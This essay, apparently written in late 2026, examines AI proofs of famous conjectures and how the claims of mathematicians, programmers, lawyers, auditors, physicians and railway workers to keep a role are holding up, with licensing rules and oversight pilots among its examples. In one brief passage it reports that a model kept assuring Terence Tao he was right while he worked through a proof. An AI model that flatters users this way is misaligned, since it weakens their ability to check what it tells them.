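In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that few of them doubted the result and that they wanted to understand why it was true. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with Thurston's later remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

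Thurston's view is important because he held it long before AI could prove anything of note. When a profession identifies its core work before machines take over the rest, it is harder to suspect it of just claiming whatever is left. But universities kept hiring mathematicians mainly for the theorems they proved. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, call this an "ownership culture", centred on who proved what first.

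### The proofs of 2026

In January 2026, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University was still telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics, as he recalled that November in *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026). In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart.

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture held that a map built from polynomials must be reversible if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The counterexample has determinant −2 and sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. According to *After Leiden* (2026), the cover article of the Canadian Mathematical Society's magazine *CMS Notes*, the mathematician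 Akhil Mathew posed the question and Claude found the map in a few hours. The mathematician Terence Tao then explained the counterexample. The map comes from multiplying polynomials, and different factors can give the same product, as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 do.

*CMS Notes* concludes that the machine produced the example and "a human supplied the reason". The division was less clean than that, since the same article mentions that Tao worked through the example in a session with a model, which kept assuring him that he was right.

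In August, Anthropic's staff asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. They helped mostly by telling it to "believe in yourself" after a first attempt failed, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports. Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. It did not prove the hypothesis but improved a related bound, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct" of the request. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

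Alpöge contributed much more to the proof of the full hypothesis, which he released on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement. Alpöge wrote that he was trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he found the right real situation to carry them over to. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

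He gives one example. Mathematicians long ago proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for a number system built from polynomials, and one proof uses a function that vanishes many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. The simplified setting suggested using *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another, as a substitute. For a weighted count of primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, each replacing one repetition. Alpöge thought that line alone would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

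Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. This supports the claim that human expertise complements AI, but nobody has tried the same model without Alpöge. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof also came only six months after the first famous result, and that Tao had recently guessed an AI-assisted proof would come in 2050.

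Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and by the next day several independent checking programs had confirmed it. He did not publish a paper explaining it. One expert told *Quanta* that his outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would take about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had predicted that others would greatly simplify the argument, "likely immediately". Five days after the release, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too.

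### What mathematicians say is left

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. Its signatories hold that expert knowledge is essential for articulating "new and significant research questions", and that credit and responsibility belong to humans. In a statement published by the University of Edinburgh, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze welcomed the declaration and said that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. In July Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proof, told Fortune (2026) that understanding comes down to knowing what to ask.

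On 11 September, days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, 25 Fields medallists issued a sharper statement, which Tao posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 summarised it at length in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). The medallists called problem-solving a tool and a proxy for understanding, and said that AI companies were racing to maximise the proxy. They argued that even correct and original ideas from AI cannot come alive unless mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject.

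In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he predicted that the objections "will not age well" because what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already accept a classification of certain symmetries, the finite simple groups, whose proof spans thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb.

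Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, took part in the workshop that led to the Leiden Declaration but did not sign it. His *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* suggests that future researchers might select from a large body of AI-generated mathematics and write books that make it intelligible. If one person gets a model to solve an important problem and another explains the solution so that others can learn from it, he would give most of the credit to the second. But he then asks of his own suggestion what he asks of every proposed human role: "why do you think that AI wouldn't be able to do it?" A later chatbot might ask a reader about her tastes and write the ideal textbook for her.

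He expects AI to become better than people at posing problems and building theories too, possibly within two or three years and possibly much later. None of the other statements includes even a rough date. The dates below are no later than mid-2029, the end of his shorter estimate, and are earlier where the evidence could arrive sooner.

| Statement | Kind of claim | What would refute it | By when |
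|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are needed to articulate significant new questions (Leiden Declaration, June; Buzzard, July) | Capability | Mathematicians who don't know the source choose to work on AI-posed questions as often as on colleagues' questions | Mid-2029 |
| Credit and responsibility belong to humans (Leiden Declaration) | Authority | Nothing, as a rule. As a description of practice it had failed by November, since Anthropic listed Claude as an author | Already |
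| A machine cannot by itself tell what is new, what is sound or whose work it builds on (*CMS Notes*, September) | Capability | On soundness, machine-written proofs that pass a checker. On the rest, models that trace the sources of new proofs as well as specialists do | Soundness already, the rest by the end of 2027 |
| AI's ideas need mathematicians to develop them (Fields medallists, September) | Capability | Models take an AI-found method into several other fields before any person has explained it | End of 2028 |
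| People will be needed to interpret mathematical culture (Etingof and Gerovitch, October) | Mostly preference | Students and researchers who can choose freely learn as much from AI and seek out human teachers no more often | Mid-2029 |
| The Riemann proof needed an expert guide (*Quanta*, November) | Complementarity | A model proves something comparable, such as the extended form of the hypothesis that Alpöge expects next, with no expert steering | End of 2027 |

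The medallists' claim has already had a partial test. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins with a result that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends on 16 November. An idea from OpenAI's mass release, which Williams puts at 706 results, therefore contributed to the most famous theorem in the subject within six weeks, but a mathematician helped to develop it, as the medallists said somebody must.

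The claim about responsibility is weaker than it looks, for a different reason. David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told *Quanta* that authorship used to combine many things, such as having the idea, writing the text, answering questions and being embarrassed by a mistake. A checked proof leaves little to be embarrassed about. Lean guarantees only the statement as somebody encoded it, so a person still has to confirm that the code means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That is real work, but it requires reading only a short statement and the definitions behind it, rather than 17 million lines.

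Outside formal proof, judging answers still takes substantial work. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading it critically himself. He does not treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. This is the problem of the pharmacist and the second machine, and here the person still adds something. Formalisation is shrinking this part of the work, though. *CMS Notes* reports that a machine wrote more than a million lines of Lean in three weeks to verify the unit-distance result. People had written two and a third million lines in nine years for Lean's main library.

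### Programmers: from writing to specifying and reviewing

Programmers have been automating their own work since the 1950s. The first programs that translated readable formulas into machine instructions were called "automatic programming". John Backus, who led the IBM team that built one of them, Fortran, later recalled that many programmers of the time saw themselves as a priesthood guarding mysteries too complex for ordinary people. Turing's prediction about the masters had come true within a decade. The translators came into general use, programming became cheaper, and the number of programmers grew, much as the number of radiologists did after film disappeared.

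Programmers also identified the core of their work early. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's main operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that the hard part of software was "the specification, design, and testing of this conceptual construct", not the labour of writing it down in code. Like Thurston's remark on understanding, his argument predates language models, so it can't be an excuse made up in response to them.

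Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer's daily contribution in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

The second figure is hard to reconcile with the word "review". If an engineer spent one hour a day reading code in 2024, and the amount to read has grown in proportion, reading all of it at the same speed would now take 45 hours a day. Some of the extra code is probably repetitive and quick to skim, but engineers must still be reading only a selection, reading summaries, or leaving most of the checking to tests and other models. Reviewing is therefore already passing to machines, less than two years after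 programmers began to describe it as the part of the job they would keep.

A company could test the claim with its existing records by comparing how often faults reached customers after similar software changes, some reviewed by an engineer and others only by another model. If the rates were the same by the end of 2027, engineers' ability to catch more faults would no longer be a reason for human review, though a bank's regulator might still require it.

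In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Margondai, Rader and colleagues conclude from experiments across several fields that the human contribution should move towards specification, verification and oversight, though they find this shift barely visible in labour-market data. They also list genuinely novel problems and long tasks among the lasting human advantages, citing tests in which people outscored AI agents by two to one when both had 32 hours but lost badly when both had two hours. Developments in mathematics in 2026 have made the claim about novel problems out of date. On long tasks, the evaluator METR reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

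Specifying is harder to define because its meaning keeps changing. An engineer once had to describe each function of a program, then each feature, and may now ask only for a payment page that loses fewer customers. All of these count as specification, so "humans specify" could remain true even if the human wrote only one sentence. A fair test would give engineers and models the same vague request from a real customer, let both ask questions, and have the customer choose between the finished products without knowing who made them. If customers chose the models' products at least half the time by the end of 2028, skill at working out what people want would no longer be a reason to keep an engineer.

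### Wanting a problem and choosing a good one

The customer in that test still has to want something, and some mathematicians rest their case on the same point. A program could print correct sums of fifty-digit numbers for ever and nobody would care, whereas the distribution of the primes matters because people want to know about it. On this view, machines can take over solving problems, but people must still want the answers, since a question is only worth answering to someone. Etingof and Gerovitch say that AI may eventually become better than people even at formulating and prioritising questions, but that the purpose of finding truths is to expand human knowledge. *CMS Notes* applies the point to the reader, calling understanding "not something a machine can have in your place".

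That is true in the same way that nobody else can exercise for you. It is a good reason for people to go on learning mathematics, but a weak one for employing mathematicians. A patient's wish to get well does not make her a doctor. Anyone curious about prime numbers can now ask a model, and *Fortune* quotes the investor Garry Tan welcoming the return of the "gentleman scientist" who pays to pursue his own curiosity. To defend the profession, mathematicians also need to claim that trained people have a skill, usually called taste, for choosing better questions than amateurs or machines do.

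Skill at choosing questions can be measured, at least roughly. Mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because so much depended on it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) mentions hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". Researchers could train a model on questions posed before 1990, ask it which would prove fruitful, and check its predictions against what happened next. The record of mathematics would help develop and test this skill as decades of weather data did for forecasting, though with far fewer cases and much slower feedback.

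Since the 1980s, computer programs have produced questions that mathematicians wanted to answer. Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated conjectures about networks, including one that the average distance between two points in a connected network is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links among them. Fan Chung, a leading expert on networks, thought this conjecture interesting enough to prove, and published the proof in 1988.

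The best controlled evidence comes from AI research, not mathematics. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 79 researchers blindly judge ideas from a language model and from 49 experts. The judges rated the model's ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Once reviewers saw the results, they rated the experts' ideas higher. So taste was a measurable skill, and experts had more of it than the models of that time, but their advantage showed only after the ideas had been carried out. Those models were much weaker than the ones that produced the proofs of 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with current models.

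The most famous proofs of 2026 all answered questions that people had posed, in one case 167 years earlier. This is weak evidence about whether models can pose good questions, because the companies chose famous problems to show what their models could do. Gowers thinks mathematicians keep some power over which questions are worth asking, since a company could not persuade them to care about results they found dull. But a model can learn to pose good questions whether the test is that mathematicians like them or that they prove fruitful, and under the second test mathematicians' preferences no longer matter.

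People acquire taste slowly, mostly during a doctorate. *CMS Notes* argues that only long struggle with unsolved problems builds it, and that students who hand the struggle to a machine will not develop it. *Fortune* reported in July that PhD admissions at top research universities were down 15%, the second consecutive fall, and that George Washington University's mathematics doctorate would admit no funded students. Universities are making these decisions several years before any test of fruitfulness could produce results. If they train few mathematicians in the meantime, the models may end up with better taste than the people who remain, even if the models do not improve.

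## Lawyers, auditors and prescribers on responsibility and the licence

The mathematicians who signed the Leiden Declaration said that responsibility for mathematical work belongs to humans. Licensed professions make much the same claim, backed by law. As with the wedding officiant, the claim holds until somebody changes the rule, however good machines become. For most of two centuries, English solicitors had a near-monopoly on conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a house from seller to buyer. In 1985 Parliament created a rival occupation, the licensed conveyancer, although solicitors had not become any worse at the work. The first licensed conveyancers were in business two years later.

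Professions that defend a task on these grounds tend to confuse liability, answerability and the licence. A person or company is *liable* if a court can make them pay, or punish them, when the work goes wrong. They are *answerable* if they can explain a decision to the people it affects, take criticism of it and put things right. A *licence* is the state's permission to do the work. A bakery is liable when its van hits a cyclist, even if the owner was asleep and can't explain the crash. A junior accountant may be able to explain every figure in a set of accounts that she has no licence to sign.

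In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief for a passenger suing an airline, and it invented six court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so Peter LoDuca, who was, signed the brief without checking the decisions. LoDuca's licence allowed him to file the brief and his signature made him liable for it, but he could not explain decisions he had never read. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in lawyers using a reliable AI tool, since existing rules already make them responsible for what they file.

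### Document review and the practice of law

David Lola, a lawyer living in North Carolina, spent 15 months from 2012 reviewing documents for a lawsuit that the law firm Skadden, Arps was handling. An agency paid him $25 an hour, and he worked 45 to 55 hours a week. American employers must normally pay time and a half beyond 40 hours, but not to lawyers who are practising law. Lola sued for overtime, arguing that he had not been practising law. The extra $12.50 an hour would come to between $4,000 and $12,000 over the whole job.

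Lola said he had looked for set search terms, sorted documents into categories that others had chosen, and blacked out passages according to a protocol. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the federal appeals court for New York revived it in *Lola v. Skadden* (2015). Under the North Carolina law that applied, practising law required at least some independent judgement, and Lola said he had used none. The judges also relied on both sides' agreement at the hearing that somebody who does "tasks that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" is not practising law. The parties then settled, so no court decided how much judgement Lola had used.

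The court in effect defined legal practice as whatever software cannot do, so the practice of law shrinks each time the software improves. Later in 2015 a federal judge in the same city ruled against William Henig, who had reviewed documents for another large firm, Quinn Emanuel. The judge held that Henig was practising law because deciding which documents were relevant and which were protected by legal privilege took enough legal judgement. Language models now make both kinds of decision. Taken literally, the reasoning in *Lola* would mean that Henig's work no longer counts as practising law. Eventually drafting an ordinary lease would not count either, and a lawyer who drafted leases all day could claim overtime.

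Courts are unlikely to define legal practice as only the work machines cannot do, partly because the *Lola* ruling was a summary order, which does not bind later judges. That definition would also gradually remove two protections the profession wants to keep. Law firms avoid paying overtime for document review when it counts as legal practice, and a broad definition lets bar associations keep outsiders from doing the work.

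The American Bar Association, the largest organisation of American lawyers, issued its first formal ethics opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in 2024. It is advisory, since the states make the binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers may not rely on AI tools alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that requires a lawyer's personal judgement or participation, but they may work from a tool's analysis or draft. A lawyer must understand roughly what the tool can and can't do, protect clients' confidential information, and check the output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. She remains fully responsible for the work, however much checking she does.

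In one of the association's examples, a lawyer who wants a tool to summarise a large set of long contracts may first test it on a smaller group, reading those contracts herself and comparing them with the summaries. If the summaries are accurate, she need not read the rest. So American legal ethics already allows a machine to do some tasks that no human repeats, as long as a lawyer takes responsibility for them. The association also thought it conceivable that lawyers would one day have to use such tools to do some work competently.

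### Garfield, a law firm without a lawyer on each case

England has gone further by authorising a law firm that provides its services through AI. English law lets anyone, or any program, give legal advice, but it reserves a short list of activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people and firms. Garfield AI needed authorisation because it helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield as the first such firm. Garfield charged as little as £2 for a letter chasing payment and £50 for a claim form.

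The regulator's conditions separate the licence, accountability and the explanation of decisions quite clearly. Garfield holds the licence as a firm. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as any other. For explaining decisions, the conditions require the client to approve each step before the system acts, and they bar the system from proposing case law because the regulator thought the risk of invented cases too great. The ban on proposing case law limits what the system is allowed to do, but it rests on a judgement about what the system can do reliably, so it could lapse as models improve.

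The regulator did not require a solicitor to make each decision. Philip Young, a former commercial litigator who co-founded Garfield, said at the launch that he was reading everything the system produced and planned to move to checking samples. Without Garfield, many of its customers would have had no lawyer and would have written off the debt, because paying a solicitor by the hour to recover £800 seldom makes sense.

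### What the audit opinion reserves

American accountants tried to prepare for automation earlier than most professions. In the late 1990s their main body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, ran the CPA Vision Project, which consulted thousands of members on what the profession should look like by 2011. Participants worried that software was replacing their traditional skills, and concluded that accountants should respond to what the market wanted and stop depending on regulation to keep them in business. Most of the five core competencies listed in the project's report have close counterparts in the institute's competency framework for people entering the profession, revised in 2018.

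| Vision Project, 1998 | Nearest items in the framework for new entrants, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Communication and leadership skills | Communication; leadership |
| Strategic and critical thinking skills | Strategic perspective; decision-making |
| Focus on the customer, client and market | Customer perspective |
| Interpretation of converging information | Measurement analysis and interpretation |
| Technologically adept | Technology and tools |

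The newer framework is longer and includes items such as ethical conduct, research and risk assessment, but twenty years of automation had left the original five almost unchanged. I suspect the phrases are broad enough to fit whatever accountants happen to be doing, though the accountants of 1998 may have identified lasting skills. The project used "interpretation of converging information" to mean putting financial and other information into a wider context, which a language model now does in seconds. The accountants never claimed that only people could do this, so they had no such claim to retract.

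The Vision Project's expectation about the market was less accurate. It had told accountants not to depend on regulation, but regulation later supplied much of their work. Accounting firms did sell more consulting until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron's audit in 2000 and $27 million from other services. In the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to companies they audit. It also gave auditors the new job of examining larger companies' internal financial controls as well as their accounts.

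The law reserves only a narrow part of auditing for accountants. Companies listed in the United States must publish accounts with an opinion from an independent accounting firm on whether they give a fair picture in all material respects. The firm must be registered with a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. No rule requires a person to look at the invoices, and software can now go through all of them. Accountants must still plan and supervise the audit and judge whether the evidence is sufficient. In the United States the firm signs the report and, since 2017, has had to name the partner in charge in a separate filing, whereas in Britain the partner signs personally on the firm's behalf.

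Investors have shown how small the part reserved for licence holders can be. Outsiders may not own a majority of a licensed American audit firm, so since 2021 private equity funds have bought into several large ones by having them split in two. One firm, owned by licensed accountants, keeps the audit opinions. A separate company takes the tax and consulting business. It usually employs most of the staff and lends them to the audit firm for audits.

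People usually justify reserving the audit signature for licensed auditors by saying it protects investors. In 2023, however, the oversight board's inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they examined, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct, so this is not the failure rate of audits in general. Still, the finding suggests that a licensed signature is a weaker guarantee of the work behind it than the public probably assumes.

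### The American Medical Association on titles and licences

The AMA's existing policy already required a "qualified human" to intervene at specified points where AI influences a clinical decision. The association defines this person as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service independently, without AI. Few physicians may meet that standard for cases as hard as the journal cases in Microsoft's study.

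Some members of the American Medical Association wanted an explicit ban on licences for machines. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution that the physician Roxanne Tyroch put to the association's private practice section in March, calls for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". She cited three changes or attempted changes to the rules: Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions, a bill in Congress (H.R. 238) would allow approved AI to prescribe, and the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, had drafted a model law for autonomous AI providers.

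In June the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). The delegates also told the association to push for laws under which AI tools work at the treating physician's direction. On licences they asked only for a study, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026).

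The delegates gave different kinds of reasons for the rule. One described a program that mistook a patient's haemoglobin of 11.2, which is slightly low for most adults, for an HbA1c of 11.2, a measure of average blood sugar that would mean severe diabetes, and so diagnosed diabetes. This is an argument about capability, and if it were the only reason for the rule, the rule should lapse once programs stop making such mistakes. Leanna Knight, a resident physician, argued that even if AI became more efficient than doctors, nobody should give up "the humanity of being someone's doctor" for it. She also warned that poor communities might get algorithms while others got physicians, which is a reason to regulate who gets which. Both of her objections would apply however good the software became.

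Later in the year the association took two positions that are in tension. In October it published a framework for *agentic* AI, meaning systems that act on their own over several steps. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework sets out four questions to guide liability and licensure. In November the AMA announced new policy under the heading "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". If evidence can earn a machine clinical authority, enough evidence ought in principle to earn it a licence, but the November heading rules that out.

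The two are compatible if the association lets machines take on particular tasks while keeping the licence for people. On that reading, it makes sense that its press release said AI can augment physicians "but don't call it doctor". The AMA describes this as a line between a tool that supports care and the practice of medicine. A patient should know whether she is talking to a person, however good the program is. But a rule about titles doesn't settle what a program may do when it isn't called a doctor.

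### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has changed the rule itself, though only as an experiment. A 2024 law set up a state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to relax particular state rules for a company during a trial. Under one agreement, the company Doctronic lets an AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, for about $4 each. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI renews prescriptions on its own. Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

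At the AMA's June meeting, LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, objected that renewing drugs for depression, diabetes or blood clotting is more than an administrative step, according to Awesome Capital. She also listed controlled substances, which the pilot excludes. She is right that a renewal is a chance to notice that a patient has got worse. But many renewals now go through on a click, so to judge her argument we would need to know how often human prescribers use that chance.

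A second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further by letting the AI start treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a system from Nolla Health that prescribes for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

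At first the physician makes the final decision. Then, up to the 500th patient, she can stop a treatment that has already begun. After that she inspects a system, much as an auditor would.

The early stages include too few patients to reliably reveal rare mistakes. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, the first 100 patients have a 63% chance of including at least one such mistake, and the first 500 a 99% chance. If it makes one in 1,000, the chances are about 10% and 39%. Physicians could therefore finish the closely supervised stages without seeing the rare mistake that matters most. This is probably a sensible trade-off for acne creams, because the harm is usually mild and patients stop using a cream that burns, but it would be much harder to defend for a blood thinner.

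The pilots will also produce evidence about the physicians, and Utah could publish how often they overruled the AI at each stage and how often they were right. If they overruled it once in 500 patients and were wrong, the argument that their approval protects patients would be hard to defend, at least for acne.

### Whether only a human can answer for a decision

Behind many of these rules is an argument that would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. In full, it goes something like this:

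1. People are entitled to have somebody answer for a decision that seriously affects them.
2. To answer for a decision is to give reasons for it, accept blame if they were bad, and make amends.
3. A machine can do none of this in earnest, because it has nothing to lose and cannot keep a promise.
4. So a human must make such decisions, or at least approve them.

Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, think experts are turning into orchestrators, who direct AI systems and vouch for work that they often could not have done themselves. They count the ability to make commitments, and to restore trust after breaking one, as part of expertise. In their view, judgement and answerability "should not be turned over to the machines". The "should" makes this an authority claim. Their account also conflicts with the AMA's definition of a qualified human, which requires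 a person who answers for a machine's decision to be able to do the work unaided.

The usual reply to the claim that people who have been harmed are entitled to an answer is that they often want money for their care more than anything else, and companies and insurers can pay it even if no human made the decision that caused the harm. Since the 1980s, the United States has used a tax on each vaccine dose to compensate people injured by vaccines, without requiring them to prove fault. Doctronic's insurance works similarly. The AMA also concedes that liability doesn't need a physician, since its own policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures and insure against them.

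Being answerable for a decision means explaining it as well as paying for mistakes, and explaining is harder. A program can produce fluent reasons unrelated to how it reached its decision. People do this too, but a program is easier to test. If its stated reason for refusing a prescription renewal is a kidney result, a tester can change only that result and see whether the program now approves the renewal. She can repeat this thousands of times, which no doctor would tolerate. In June the AMA called on health insurers that use AI to refuse payment to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind each refusal. The association also wants a physician to review the decision.

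Firms also have something to lose, contrary to the claim that only humans do. Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees worldwide when prosecutors charged it over the shredding of Enron documents. It gave up auditing public companies in 2002 after its conviction, which the Supreme Court reversed three years later, too late to save the firm. A firm can make promises, lose its licence and go out of business. Defenders of the claim can fairly answer that this works only because the people who own and run the firm dread the result. An AI company that has raised $20 million may also be unable to pay for a large disaster that exceeds its insurance, and its founders can start another company, whereas a doctor who loses her licence usually can't go on practising.

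These are good reasons to insist that an identifiable human with something serious at stake answers for what the machine does, but they don't establish that a human must make or approve each decision. A restaurant owner answers for food poisoning caused by a faulty fridge without having inspected every plate, and Garfield's solicitors answer for letters they may not have read. To justify human approval of each decision, a profession must also argue that people who have to answer for each one catch mistakes that the machine and a sampling check would miss. Trials can test this claim about complementarity.

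The exceptions are decisions where the person affected is owed another person's judgement for its own sake. Criminal sentencing is the most likely example, because many people think a prisoner is entitled to have a fellow citizen decide the punishment and face him while doing so. A few medical decisions may also qualify, such as ending treatment for a patient who can no longer speak for herself, but renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets does not.

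The AMA's liability policy also makes it harder to say what the physician is answering for, because it holds that physicians should not be liable for an AI tool's performance when they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality. That is fair, since physicians can't inspect the software. But a physician who sees only a weekly sample of prescriptions will have no reason to know about most of those that go wrong, so she can answer for how she checked the sample but for very little of what the patients received.

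## Firemen, flight engineers and pilots on watching the machine

When machines took over most of the work of locomotive firemen and airline flight engineers, their unions argued that watching was itself the job, and that safety required somebody to do it. These workers had much less other work left than a doctor who checks a weekly sample of an AI's prescriptions and still treats her own patients. A job that consists of watching, checking, approving or stopping a machine's work is an *oversight role*.

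### Firemen without a fire

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and kept up the steam pressure. He also watched the track on the left, because the engineer (the American term for a driver) sat on the right and the long boiler blocked his view of the other side. A diesel has no fire and no boiler, but in 1937 the American railroads agreed to carry a fireman on most diesels.

Ten years later the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen asked for a second fireman on main-line diesels, so that one could stay in the cab at all times while the other worked in the engine room, according to Emergency Board No. 70's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1949). Presidents appoint such boards to investigate labour disputes that threaten interstate transport. Board No. 70 rejected the union's request.

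By 1959 the railroads were campaigning against "featherbedding", the practice of keeping more workers than a job needs, which they said cost them $500 million a year. The union replied that a fireman was a second pair of eyes and could take over if the engineer collapsed. Both sides put the dispute to a Presidential Railroad Commission with five members from the unions, five from the railroads and five from outside the industry. In February 1962, after 96 days of hearings, the outside members recommended gradually eliminating more than 40,000 firemen's jobs on freight and yard trains, according to Time's *Railroads*. They found that such trains rarely needed a fireman for safety, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R* (1969).

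They also set the condition that no yard locomotive should run without a fireman until it had a working dead-man control, a pedal or handle that stops the locomotive when the driver lets go. This device replaced the relief driver. It doesn't need to drive the train, because a stopped train is usually safe.

The lookout was harder to mechanise, and the railroads never denied that they needed one. According to the later *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Emergency Board No. 154, 1963), the railroads accepted most of the firemen's work as necessary: watching the left side, passing signals to the engineer, and finding and correcting faults in the locomotive. They were content to keep the fireman on passenger diesels, which had only two men in the cab, but freight diesels usually had three, and the railroads thought two could do all the work. Although the union had shown that the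 fireman's task mattered, it had not shown that the task required a separate person.

Emergency Board No. 154 thought nobody could settle the question in general, since "safety" meant little apart from particular trains and places. The board suggested letting railroads leave firemen's jobs unfilled as they fell vacant. The union would have 15 days to negotiate each case and, if that failed, would bear the burden of proving that the change unduly endangered safety or overburdened the rest of the crew. The job would stay unfilled in the meantime. The union refused to negotiate on those terms.

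Congress then imposed arbitration, for the first time in peacetime. In November 1963 the arbitrators ruled that the railroads could eliminate 90% of the firemen's jobs, with both union members of the panel dissenting, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963). Time put the number of firemen on freight and yard diesels at 33,000, so the ruling covered about 30,000 jobs, to be eliminated gradually. Canada had already gone through the same argument. OKthePK's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads* describes a brief strike against the Canadian Pacific in January 1957, which ended when both sides agreed to a Royal Commission. The commission reported the following year that freight and yard diesels did not need firemen.

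American freight railroads later removed most of their brakemen as well, and the usual crew is now an engineer and a conductor. The unions make much the same safety argument for keeping the conductor. They had more success with it in 2024, when the Federal Railroad Administration issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains.

### The third seat in the cockpit

Flight engineers began as flying mechanics. In the 1930s Pan American carried them to repair aircraft at remote airfields, as Nick Komons, the Federal Aviation Administration's historian, recounts in FAA's *World* (1981). After the Second World War, pilots wanted them on domestic flights because, they said, two people could not deal with all the instruments, levers and switches in the new four-engine DC-6 and still fly properly. The DC-6 had 445 that needed the pilots' attention, while the old two-engine DC-3 had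 188.

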